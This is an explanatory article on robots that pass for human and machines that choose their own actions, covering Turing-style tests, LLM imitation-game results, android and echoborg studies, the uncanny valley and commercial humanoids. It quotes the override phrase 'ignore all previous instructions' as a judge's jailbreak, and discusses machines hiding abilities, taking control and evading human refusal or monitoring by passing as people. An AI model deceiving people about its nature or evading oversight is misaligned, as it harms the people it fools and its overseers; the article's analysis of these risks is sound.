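# Robots That Pass for Human: Whether They Could Be Safely Deployed, and the Risks of Machines That Decide for Themselves

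## What do "indistinguishable from a human" and "thinks for itself" mean?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things within them. Nearly all robots in use today look like machines, such as factory arms, carts and vacuum cleaners. No existing robot both passes for a person and runs on software that chooses its own actions. Writers have imagined such a robot for more than a century, and some engineers are now developing lifelike skin and faces, while others are developing software that lets a robot work out for itself how to do a job. A robot can pass for human without choosing its own actions, or choose its own actions without passing for human, and the two abilities bring different dangers.

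The word "robot" comes from a story in which robots both pass for human and think for themselves. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word in his play *R. U. R.* (1920), though he credited his brother Josef with inventing it. It comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory makes robots out of synthetic flesh, and visitors mistake them for people. One visitor, Helena Glory, offers her hand to the manager's secretary and has to apologise when she learns that the secretary is a robot. A synopsis in the English edition describes the robots as "living automats, without souls, desires or feelings". By the end they have killed every human but one, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

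### Bodies, and the software that moves them

A humanoid is a robot of roughly human shape, which *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) defines as a head, arms and usually two legs. That shape alone does not make a robot pass for human. An android is a humanoid that also has skin, hair and a face, so that it resembles a person in detail. Humanoids of any kind are still rare. The paper gives about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, compared with some 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single task such as spray-painting cars.

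A humanoid or android may have little or no decision-making software. In teleoperation, a remote operator watches through the robot's cameras and steers it, often with a headset and hand controllers, and the robot copies the operator's movements. Someone who sees only the robot can easily mistake the operator's skill for the robot's own.

The alternative that now interests roboticists most is the foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on such models. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid to bring water for her pills. Designs differ, but a typical route from that sentence to a glass of water looks like this:

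1. Cameras take a picture, and sensors in the joints measure where the arms and legs are. Software cuts the picture into small squares and the sentence into pieces of words, and converts all of it into lists of numbers.
2. The model processes picture and sentence together, so that the word "water" gives more weight to the squares that show a tap or a glass.
3. The model produces a plan, often as short sub-tasks in words: go to the kitchen, take a glass, fill it, carry it back. (Some developers use a large model for the plan and a smaller, faster one for what follows; others train one network to do everything.)
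4. For the current sub-task, the model outputs a movement for the next fraction of a second, say the right hand three centimetres forward with the fingers closing.
5. A simpler and much faster program, the controller, works out how hard each motor must push to produce that movement while the robot stays upright.
6. The robot moves, the cameras take another picture, and the cycle starts again. If the glass has slipped, the new picture shows it lower in the hand and the next movement changes.

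The imagined care robot has an extra stage between planning and moving, in which it generates possible outcomes and picks the safest plan. With or without this stage, no engineer writes a rule for this particular glass in this particular kitchen. The robot learns to turn pictures into movements by training on examples, many of them recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. So engineers can test the robot in the kitchens they have, but they can't work out from its program how it will behave in a new one.

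### Indistinguishable to whom?

A robot passes for human when an observer takes it for one, which depends on who the observer is, which senses they use and how long they have. A shop mannequin can pass for a customer for about a second to someone hurrying past. A synthetic voice may pass on the telephone. An android behind a reception desk might pass at ten metres but fail at a handshake, when the visitor notices its cold palm. Even if it passed the handshake, a flatmate would notice that it never eats. A roboticist listens for motor noise, while a small child or a person with failing eyesight may not look for any signs at all. Unqualified, "indistinguishable from a human" would mean that nobody could ever tell the difference by any means, including X-rays. Nobody could establish that, and most of the risks can come from robots that fall far short of it.

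Philosophers proposed tests for humanlike machines long before such machines existed. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reproduces, Descartes imagined machines that resembled our bodies and imitated our actions as closely as possible, and argued that conversation would still expose them. They might utter words, he wrote, but they could not arrange them into a fitting answer to whatever someone said in their presence. He thought engineers might manage the body but not the conversation, yet machines that converse well arrived before machines with convincing bodies.

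In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) deliberately left the body out of his "imitation game". An interrogator in a separate room tries to work out from typed answers which of two people is the man and which is the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often as before. Typing hides looks, touch and voice, which Turing thought drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in "artificial flesh".

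One of Turing's sample exchanges shows that passing for human is different from being clever. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A correct, instant answer would reveal that the witness was a machine, so a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Turing recognized that this was unfair, and that a man pretending to be a machine would also do very badly at arithmetic. He accepted the unfairness because the objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway.

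In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) extended Turing's test beyond typed conversation, because people also recognise objects, pick them up, and describe what is in front of them. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything real people can do, in the world of objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how real people do it. He also removed the time limit. Harnad's later paper, *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranks the tests, with pen-pal conversation below robotic performance, and sameness of internal workings above both.

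Passing for human in the ordinary sense depends on appearance, and on ability only as far as the situation calls for it. The Total Turing Test doesn't quite test for this, because Harnad wanted to know what would justify crediting a machine with a mind. He thought looks mattered little for that, since film audiences had already grown fond of robots made of tin. A tin robot could pass his test without fooling anyone in the street. An android that can only sit, smile and chat would fail the test soon after someone handed it a screwdriver, but it might pass for human all day at a reception desk.

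Researchers disagree about whether a machine would need a body to pass a text-only test. Harnad doubted that a machine that had never handled objects could talk sensibly about them for long, since its words would connect only to other words. *Peeking Behind the Screen* goes further and argues that a rigorous text-only test could be passed "only by something that had lived life as we humans had", with essentially a human body, which makes it too hard to be a useful test of intelligence. Chatbots without bodies have since done well in short text tests. That counts against the strong version of both claims, at least for the questions ordinary people ask in a few minutes, but it doesn't show what a determined expert could find out in a month.

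### Measuring the gap

Suppose observers call an android human in 60 per cent of encounters. That number means little by itself, because nervous observers also accuse real people of being robots. What matters is the comparison:

gap = (how often observers call a person human) − (how often they call the robot human)

If observers call real people human 90 per cent of the time under the same conditions, the android's 60 per cent leaves a gap of 30 points, and observers can often tell the difference. If they call real people human only 60 per cent of the time, the gap is zero, and their verdicts don't help distinguish the android from a person. The gap can also be negative, if observers call the android human more often than they do real people. In that case they detect some difference but mistake it for a sign that the android is the human.

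The human baseline goes back to Turing, whose own forecast looks rather modest on this scale. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators who could not tell the person from the machine would be right half the time. In a game with one of each, an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time calls the person human in 70 per cent of games and the machine human in 30 per cent, a gap of 40 points.

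A measured gap of zero can mislead in two ways. First, the sample may be too small. With 50 verdicts on robots and 50 on people, chance alone can move the gap by about 20 points in either direction; with 1,000 of each, it can move the gap by about four. Second, the judges may not be looking for machines. Commuters who never wonder whether the person opposite is a machine will call everybody human, so the gap will be zero even for a fairly crude android. That result still matters for safety, because most of the time people don't wonder, but it doesn't apply to someone who has reason to suspect a machine or who can ask questions.

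### Like anyone, like someone, like another robot

The gap compares robots with people in general, so it fits a robot that looks like a human stranger. The observer mistakes the robot for a human.

A robot could also look like a particular person, such as the observer's brother. What matters then is whether she believes it is her brother, not just whether she believes it is human. The test should compare how often she accepts the robot as her brother with how often she accepts her real brother. Familiarity makes this test much harder for the robot to pass, so a sister would be harder to fool than a bank clerk who has seen one photograph of him.

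A robot can also look exactly like another robot, even if it looks nothing like a human. Factories routinely make identical units, so a family that relies on a household robot couldn't tell by looking if someone had swapped it for another with different software or a different person at the controls. A label reading "robot" wouldn't help, because the family already knows it's a robot. They would need a way to check which robot it is and who runs it.

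### What "thinks for itself" could mean

The phrase covers at least four abilities, and arguments about dangerous robots often slide from one to another.

The most basic sense of "thinks for itself" is that someone sets the task and the machine chooses the steps. The care robot walks round the left side of the bed because a chair blocks the right. Robot vacuum cleaners do a version of this, though few people would call them independent thinkers.

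A machine may also choose intermediate goals that help it complete its task. To deliver the water, the robot first has to clear the corridor, so it moves a walking frame out of the way, and a resident who needs the frame can't reach it. Machines have long done something like this on a very small scale. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that scored each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning versions periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. The goal was always to win, but the program changed what it aimed for along the way. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener used this to argue against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except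 what someone has put in.

A robot that revised its final goals would go much further. It would stop treating the residents' requests as its job and pursue something else. In films, a machine with a mind of its own is usually one that does this.

Having experiences is a different matter again. A robot might feel something when it drops a glass, or there might be nothing that it is like to be that robot. Harnad argues that no test can settle this, his own included, because all possible evidence about behaviour and mechanism fits a machine that feels just as well as one that merely acts as if it did. (He adds that we are in the same position with one another, and give each other the benefit of the doubt.)

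Unpredictability doesn't belong on this list, though people often take it for a sign of thought. Turing pointed out that a computer with a random element, the electronic equivalent of throwing a die, is sometimes described as having free will, though he wouldn't use that phrase himself. A robot that surprises its owner may have planned the action or picked it at random.

A robot that chooses only its own steps can still cause an ordinary accident, such as picking a bad path and knocking somebody over. Arguments about losing control also depend on machines having intermediate goals, since staying switched on is useful for almost any task. These arguments become more alarming if machines revise their final goals, but they don't depend on it. None of these safety arguments requires machines to have experiences, because a machine that feels nothing can still crush a hand or follow a harmful plan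 to the end. Experience bears on whether people could wrong a robot, and people's belief that a robot has experiences may change how they treat it, whether or not the belief is true.

The early warnings fit this pattern. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He was alluding to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and scholars still disagree about how much he was joking. He said little about how machines would take control.

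Wiener did give one, nine years later. People state a purpose incompletely, and the machine carries it out literally and faster than they can follow, so they understand what it is doing only after it has done it. This can happen without the machine having feelings or rebelling. In his example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we can't step in once such a machine is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

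Wiener's warning depends heavily on whether people can step in. It has much less force when the robot is slow, an attentive person is beside it, and the stop button works. It regains that force when the robot moves quickly, works unwatched, or does harm that nobody recognises as harm until later. Wiener also held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and gave the example of a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master. The analogy supports his conclusion only if machines, like the slave, have interests of their own or something that works like interests.

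### Likeness and autonomy as two axes

Human likeness is how closely a robot's look, voice, movement and conversation resemble a person's. Autonomy is how much the robot chooses its own steps, and possibly its own intermediate goals, without a person directing each one. The two can vary independently, as four examples show.

| Example | Human likeness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shop mannequin | High at a glance, gone once somebody expects it to move | None |
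| Teleoperated android | High in face and voice, and in conversation as good as its operator's | Low: a person makes nearly all the choices |
| Warehouse robot | Very low | Moderate: it can choose a route or a grip, within a task that people set |
| Čapek's robot | Complete enough to fool a visitor face to face | High, by the end of the play |

The teleoperated android is the most instructive of the four. It may hold a brilliant conversation, but a human operator supplies it. If the android is used to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, a person has cheated her using the android as a disguise, and better control over what AI systems aim for would not have protected her. The warehouse robot is the reverse. If it runs into a worker, its appearance did not cause the accident, and a rule that robots must look like robots would not have prevented it.

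This gives a rough way of assigning a risk to its cause. If the android with a human operator poses the risk, likeness is enough to produce it, and if the warehouse robot poses it, autonomy is enough. Some risks require both. For instance, an operator can speak through only one android at a time, whereas software could run ten thousand at once, each befriending a different person. Nobody can experiment on a machine that combines the two yet, so the evidence has to come from chatbots, mechanical-looking robots, androids that pass only briefly, and people who play the robot's part, each of which lacks something that the combination would have.

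## How close are machines to passing for human?

Chatbots can pass for human in short typed conversations if they are told what kind of person to imitate. Androids have passed for a few seconds, and for longer among people who had no reason to look closely. Researchers have mostly tested conversation, appearance and movement separately, because no machine is good at all three. The closest experiment to a test of a perfect robot body used a real person's body in place of a robot's.

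### Conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's imitation game with modern chatbots. A judge typed to two "witnesses" at once on a split screen, one a person and the other a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Some earlier tests used one witness at a time, which let a trusting judge call everybody human, but here the judge had to choose between the two. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games.

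Two of the machines were large language models, which are foundation models that produce text: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers gave each a "persona prompt", written instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Overall, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 23 per cent.

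The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2026 with a longer follow-up, described in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 205 new people from Prolific, gave them fifteen minutes per game, and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human. If the judges had been guessing, every figure would be close to 50 per cent.

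| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not used |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not used | Not used | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA's low scores matter because they show that the judges were paying attention. Had they been clicking at random, ELIZA would have done as well as everything else. (Even so, some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude, and they didn't think an AI would be.)

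Judges called GPT-4.5 human in 73 per cent of games and the real person human in the other 27 per cent, a gap of 27 − 73, or −46 points. For fooling people, 73 per cent is a better result than 50 per cent, but a machine that was indistinguishable from a person would score 50. The judges noticed a difference and misread it, so anyone who knew this could have reversed each verdict and been right 73 per cent of the time.

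Part of GPT-4.5's success may not last. It seems to have matched what judges expected of a human stranger online better than the actual strangers did. If people come to expect machines to talk like shy, slangy twenty-year-olds, talking that way could start to identify GPT-4.5 as a machine, although its developers could then change the persona.

LLaMa's 56 per cent looks much closer to true indistinguishability, but it averages two groups of judges who behaved differently. The students identified the real person slightly more than half the time, a margin that chance could easily explain. The Prolific judges picked LLaMa over the real person in 65 per cent of games, well beyond chance. The students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life. If so, it is harder for a machine to pass as a member of a close group than as a stranger.

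Judges still did badly when given fifteen minutes instead of five, but the extra time may have helped a little. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's score fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17, though drops of this size might also be chance. LLaMa's overall score was 56 per cent in both experiments, but those figures aren't directly comparable because only Prolific judges took part in the longer one. GPT-5's score of 59 per cent doesn't show whether the extra time helped, since nobody knows how it would have done in five minutes.

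The judges' methods help explain why they did so badly. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a chatbot drop its role. Few judges tried either. Neither knowing a lot about language models nor using chatbots every day reliably helped. A witness's ignorance was one of the better signs that it was human, much as Turing expected when he had his imaginary witness get a sum wrong.

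The models' scores depended heavily on the persona prompt. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa's to 38. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do it. The researchers had found the winning combination by trying five prompts on seven models. Seeming human is different from acting autonomously, and here people decided that the models should try to pass and supplied most of the plan. Jones and Bergen don't think this takes much away from the result, since developers could train a model to behave that way without a prompt. That seems right if the worry is about what a swindler could do with a chatbot, but it is less clear if the worry is about a machine that decides on its own to deceive, which this experiment didn't test.

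A robot would also have to converse aloud, and typing made the machines' job easier. The researchers delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus a little for reading and thinking, so a fifty-character answer took more than fifteen seconds. That delay looks like typing on a screen, but in a face-to-face conversation it would look as if something had gone wrong. A robot has to answer much faster, in a convincing voice and with lips that match, while looking at the right person.

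### Appearance and small movements

Much of the evidence on androids comes from machines built by the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and his collaborators. One of them, Repliee Q1expo, was a copy of the television newscaster Ayako Fujii, with silicone skin over a metal skeleton. Scientific American's *Android Science* describes a test in which Ishiguro drew back a curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth behind it, without telling them that the android would be there too. When the android sat motionless, 70 per cent realised they had seen a robot, compared with only 30 per cent when it made the tiny movements that people make without noticing.

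Those numbers are striking for the mid-2000s and suggest that movement matters at least as much as skin. But the magazine doesn't report how many people took part, or how many would have mistaken a real woman for a robot after the same glimpse. If nobody would have, the gap between person and android was 70 points for the still version and 30 for the moving one, but any such mistakes would make it smaller. The participants were also busy with the cloth, so the experiment tested whether an android can escape notice for two seconds.

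*Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android* (Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar test in which people briefly saw either an android or a human and then said which it was. The paper calls this a "total Turing test", though it was far easier than Harnad's test of that name. Ishiguro told Scientific American that an android could pass for human for two or ten seconds, but not for a whole day.

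In an Australian experiment, David Silvera-Tawil and Michael Garbutt seated a female android called Actroid F beside a woman in the same outfit and gave people five seconds to tell which was the real human. The press release *How to distinguish lifelike robots from humans* (2015) doesn't give the share who got it right. In another round, both seated figures were human, and about 50 per cent of participants said they couldn't tell which was the robot.

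People who expect a robot may suspect anyone who sits still for five seconds. If half the judges can't recognize two real people as human, their confusion over an android is weaker evidence that the android is convincing.

Von der Pütten and colleagues (2011), in *An android in the field*, put Geminoid HI-1, an android copy of Ishiguro, in an Austrian café among people who weren't expecting one. Almost half of those studied mistook it for a human. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, cite the same study as evidence that most people are not easily fooled, because a majority reported having seen a robot. If nearly every visitor would have recognized a real man as human, the gap between him and the android was a little over 50 percentage points, which is large. That is a poor result if the android has to fool a particular person, but quite a good one if it only has to go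 unnoticed by half the people in the room.

These androids had an easy role because they only sat. They had to stay seated because the air-driven motors that made their movements smooth and quiet needed a compressor, which for Repliee was the size of a refrigerator. Repliee was also less convincing up close. In *My Date With a Robot*, Epstein (2006) found its skin cold to the touch, and Ishiguro told him that the silicone dried and shrank within a year or two, which made the eyes bulge. The android could only recite recorded messages. Epstein still thought it was nothing like a mannequin because of its small movements.

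### Timing without a human face

Movement can also suggest a human when the machine's appearance rules one out. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, used iCub, a child-sized humanoid that is clearly a robot. A participant sat next to iCub, and both pressed buttons in response to signals on a screen. iCub's presses were controlled sometimes by a computer program and sometimes by another participant in a different room. According to Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects*, the participant had to say after 100 trials whether a human or a program had been in control.

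When the program was controlling iCub, people were right about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers concluded that iCub had passed a nonverbal Turing test. The program varied its reaction times within the human range, and this was apparently enough, even though their distribution (how often it was fast, average or slow) didn't match that of human reaction times.

The word "passed" needs some care here too, because participants said "human" for about half of the programmed sessions but for more than half of the sessions a person controlled. Something about the real person's timing was still getting through, though the difference must have been small, since the only clue was when a button went down.

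This result matters for teleoperation, where an observer can see the robot but may not be able to tell from its movement whether a person is controlling it. It doesn't show that a robot can move like a person, since a button press is about the simplest movement there is. The variation that makes a machine more humanlike also makes it harder to predict. Agnieszka Wykowska, one of the researchers, told Wells that a robot used purely as a tool in an operating theatre is safer when it is predictable.

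### A chatbot in a real human body

No android looks and moves enough like a human to show what would happen if its body were perfect. Corti and Gillespie, at the London School of Economics, got round this by using a person. In what they call an "echoborg", a woman wears a hidden earpiece and repeats aloud whatever a chatbot produces, so her body is human and only the words come from a machine.

The technique goes back to the late 1970s, when the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people repeat words that somebody else fed them by radio. In some trials he spoke through children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers realised that an adult was supplying the child's answers.

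In the second and third of the three studies, the echoborg relied on a researcher to relay speech, because speech recognition in 2015 was too slow and inaccurate. The researcher listened from the next room through a concealed microphone, typed what the participant said into the chatbot, and read the reply into the woman's earpiece. She paused for around five seconds on average before answering. Every conversation lasted ten minutes, and the studies differed mainly in what the participants knew beforehand.

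**Participants who knew that one of two partners was a machine.** The first study was a Turing test with a chatbot called Cleverbot and a human stranger. For 21 judges, both partners answered in text. For another 20, two women sat side by side about six feet away and spoke the answers, one for the chatbot and the other for the stranger. The judges knew that neither woman was speaking her own words. All 21 text judges identified the human, and so did 18 of the 20 who heard the answers spoken. Having women speak the answers therefore made little or no difference to the verdicts, but it raised the chatbot's rating for human-likeness from 2.1 to 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

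**Participants who knew that their partner would sound like a machine.** In the second study, each participant met only one partner. The researchers said that the partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot, and asked which. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was imitating a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite the woman speaking them. Although the words were equally odd in both conditions, seeing a person say them was enough to make most people think they were her own.

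**Participants who suspected nothing.** The third study is the most relevant to an android in ordinary life. The researchers told 41 people they would chat with another research participant, and didn't mention computers. Three chatbots supplied the replies. Of the 21 people who saw the replies as text, 14 said afterwards, before the researcher had mentioned machines, that they felt they'd been talking to a computer or robot. Of the 20 who spoke to the woman, 3 said so.

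The other 17 did not necessarily have a normal conversation. Fifteen people in the face-to-face group thought she was acting or following a script. Several guessed that the study was about how people cope with someone who breaks social rules, and others that it was about shyness, autism or speech impairments. They found her behaviour mechanical, rating her human-likeness at 2.7 out of 10, about the same as the text group's 3.0, but still concluded that she was a strange human.

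The chatbots in these studies were very weak. Cleverbot reused replies from earlier conversations with internet users, so it had no stable identity, and the researchers had to give it fixed answers for its name, job and home town. In the first study, every judge who talked to it by text recognized it as a machine. Ten years later, the language models that Jones and Bergen tested beat real people at the equivalent task. If a human body could make Cleverbot pass for an eccentric stranger, an equally convincing body with a modern language model would probably pass for an ordinary one, at least for ten minutes and to somebody who wasn't looking for a machine.

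There are reasons to be careful with that inference. A human body is better than any android's, since its lips match its words, its eyes are moist, and it nods at the right moment without being programmed to. More importantly, people in 2015 had very good reason to assume that a woman sitting opposite them was human, because no machine looked like that. Acting or autism was a better explanation than a computer. Once convincing androids exist and people know it, some would presumably suspect a computer sooner. But the laboratory setting also made people more suspicious than they would be elsewhere. Participants in psychology studies half expect a trick, and Corti and Gillespie think that fewer people would suspect acting at a party, for example.

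The contrast between the first and third studies probably matters more than any single figure. Judges almost always picked out the machine when they had been warned about it and could compare it with a real person. When nobody had mentioned machines, giving the same kind of machine a human body was enough to keep most people from suspecting it.

### The uncanny valley, and whether unease is a warning

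Many people assume that they would sense something wrong in the presence of a nearly human robot, even if they couldn't say what it was. The idea comes from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. When a robot is almost human but slightly wrong, they abruptly feel revulsion instead. The good feeling returns if the likeness becomes complete. This dip in affection is the "uncanny valley". Mori also thought that movement deepens it, so that a nearly human robot is more unsettling when it moves than when it keeps still.

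The vertical axis of Mori's uncanny valley graph represents *shinwa-kan*, a Japanese word with no settled translation. Researchers have often translated it as "familiarity". Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, consulted linguists and chose "likeability", since people can be very familiar with something they dislike. The choice of translation affects experiments, because measuring familiarity may produce different results about the valley than measuring likeability.

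One explanation for the unease is that humanlike robots disrupt the brain's constant predictions about what it will see next. iCog's *Trusting the uncanny valley* suggests that the brain expects a humanlike figure to move like a human, and that when it moves mechanically instead, the predictions become less reliable and people experience the uncertainty as discomfort. If that is right, people feel no such unease around a crude robot, which they don't expect to move like a human, or around a perfect one, which moves as they expect.

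The evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed. Silvera-Tawil reported that lifelike androids made people nervous and sometimes afraid. In the café study, however, people who recognised Geminoid HI-1 as a robot were more interested than upset, and tried to find out what it could do. Bartneck and colleagues tested the theory more directly by seating 32 students a metre away from Ishiguro, from his android double, and from the double wearing a visor that made it look more like a machine. The results didn't support the prediction that people would like the android less than the man, or that movement would make it less likeable. With only 32 people and a short scripted exchange, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The questionnaires also identified the android as a robot, which would have removed much of the unease if it comes from being unsure what the android is.

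Even if people feel uneasy, the feeling may not protect them. A Fox News writer, reporting on a robot with warm skin, called such creepy reactions "early warning signs", but the third echoborg study, the best available check on this, is discouraging. People who sat opposite the woman were less comfortable than those who read the same kind of replies on a screen (3.4 against 5.5 on a ten-point scale), yet they were much less likely to suspect a machine. They were reacting to something real, since no human had composed her words, but they put their discomfort down to her personality or to acting.

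Unease could also lead people to mistake humans for robots. If half the people in the Actroid experiment could not recognize two real humans as human, anyone who relied on a feeling of strangeness would sometimes make the same mistake. People with flat expressions, unusual speech or stiff movements would presumably be misjudged more often, since some echoborg participants took a chatbot's conversation for autism.

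If Mori was right, a robot on the far side of the uncanny valley causes no more revulsion than a person does, so the feeling fades when people would need it most. Unease might help them notice an android that nearly passes, which is useful while androids are unconvincing, but a lack of unease wouldn't show whether they were looking at a person or a machine.

### What companies are building

The best-known candidate for a humanlike robot in 2025 was IRON, a humanoid from the Chinese car maker XPeng. It had a fabric skin, and the company offered it in different builds and sexes. According to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026), presenters cut it open on stage in 2025 to prove that there was no human inside. XPeng evidently expected some viewers to suspect a person in a costume. That would be an unusual kind of passing, in which the robot's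 movement convinces people while its covering still looks like a robot's.

XPeng has since moved away from this, and showed a plainer IRON at its 2026 AI Day. According to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026), the company changed course partly because a simpler robot is cheaper and easier to build in large numbers. Brian Gu, the company's co-president, said that a humanoid for offices, shops and lobbies "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body". XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, added that clothing can block a robot's sensors, dull its sense of touch and interfere with cooling. The new version has more than 1,500 touch-sensing points on its body.

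This is one company's decision, and its engineers had told BGR that the earlier look was partly meant to provoke and get people talking. But the problem is general, because skin and clothes hold in the heat from motors and processors. A developer who wants a robot to do physical work has good reasons to leave off the parts that make it look human, unless the job requires a human appearance.

XPeng has not yet sold any IRON robots. In September 2026 its representatives told Live Science that mass production had begun. The company's latest date, BGR reports, is the first quarter of 2027. The first robots will help sell cars in XPeng's own showrooms.

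DroidUp, a start-up in Shanghai, is going the other way with a robot called Moya. Its skin is between 32 and 36 degrees Celsius, so its handshake, unlike Repliee's, would not give it away. It has cameras behind its eyes and can make small facial movements in response to people. It also walks, on a frame related to one that won a bronze medal in a robot half-marathon in Beijing in 2025. DroidUp calls the walk 92 per cent accurate, but Fox News could not establish how the figure was calculated, and it isn't obvious what it would mean. Fox News also found the skin plasticky, the eyes vacant and the movements slightly off. DroidUp planned to launch Moya in late 2026, at about $173,000, for places such as banks, museums and railway stations.

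Moya is interesting mainly because it tries to combine a humanlike face with a walking body. The androids that fooled people behind the curtain and in the café could not walk, and most humanoids that walk well have not had humanlike faces. According to the reporter, neither Moya's face nor its walk is convincing yet.

Humanoids as a whole are becoming more common. Rachman and colleagues' shipment figures imply more than a thirtyfold rise between 2024 and 2026. The 2026 figure is only a projection, but Live Science reports that one Chinese manufacturer, AGIBOT, had reached 15,000 units by June 2026, so growth on roughly this scale is plausible. It also lists Figure AI's Figure 03 as being in mass production, and notes that Tesla has delayed its Optimus robot four times since 2022. The totals cover humanoids of every kind, most of which are designed to look like machines, so none of this shows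 that androids are spreading.

Facial expressions remain difficult for anyone who wants a robot to pass for human. Corti and Gillespie describe an earlier android, Geminoid F, that could look happy, sad or neutral but struggled to look angry, surprised or afraid. An observer with no special training could notice this by telling the robot bad news and watching its face.

A robot's hands matter only when somebody expects it to use them. Each hand on the production version of IRON has 21 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can move, one fewer than on the prototype. That figure doesn't measure how well the software can use the hand to pick up a wet glass or do up a button. Live Science points out that robots still tend to work slowly or go badly wrong outside controlled conditions. XPeng and DroidUp have chosen greeting people and guiding them around showrooms as their robots' first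 jobs, and these hide the weakness because the robot can spend most of its day talking and pointing.

Batteries limit how long a robot can pass for human. When IRON runs low, it walks to a charging cabinet and plugs itself in. A visitor may not see this in ten minutes, but a colleague on the same shift would see it on the first day.

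## What could a machine do by passing for human that it could not do otherwise?

People who fear convincing humanlike machines often argue that mimicry would free a machine from its current limits. The argument has two versions, which need different evidence. According to the capability version, a machine that can reproduce any human behaviour can do anything people do through their behaviour, such as teaching a class or running a company. In the access version, a machine could escape many limits without new abilities, because people enforce those limits by refusing machines, watching them, charging for them or reporting them. People won't do any of this if they can't tell that they are dealing with a machine.

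### The capability version

A machine that imitated people well enough could also do their work, because people teach, negotiate and repair gearboxes by speaking, writing and moving. If nobody could ever distinguish a robot's behaviour from a mechanic's, the robot would have to be able to repair gearboxes. Otherwise, a customer could tell the two apart by trying to drive the car after the repair.

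Passing for human would require every human skill only if the judge could set any task and take as long as they liked. Harnad's Total Turing Test comes close to this. It also matters whom the robot imitates. Most people can't repair a gearbox, so a robot that can't repair one could still pass for a stranger. To show every human skill, it would have to pass for a mechanic among mechanics and a surgeon among surgeons. Even then, it couldn't do things that depend on more than behaviour, such as donating a kidney or inheriting a house.

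A short conversation comes nowhere near showing that a machine can do everything any adult can. Suppose a machine fails at 5 per cent of those things. If a judge tests ten of them at random, the machine will pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), but with a hundred its chance of passing them all falls below 1 per cent. Real judges don't pick at random either. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, which is what chatbots are best at.

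William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that there is no single Turing Test, only various Turing-like tests. He distinguishes two kinds, using labels from Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wanted to ban machines that pass for people. In "friendly conversation", an ordinary person chats with the machine without particularly trying to catch it out. In "aggressive probing", an expert looks for abilities the machine lacks. A chatbot can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, and only the second gives much evidence of what else it can do.

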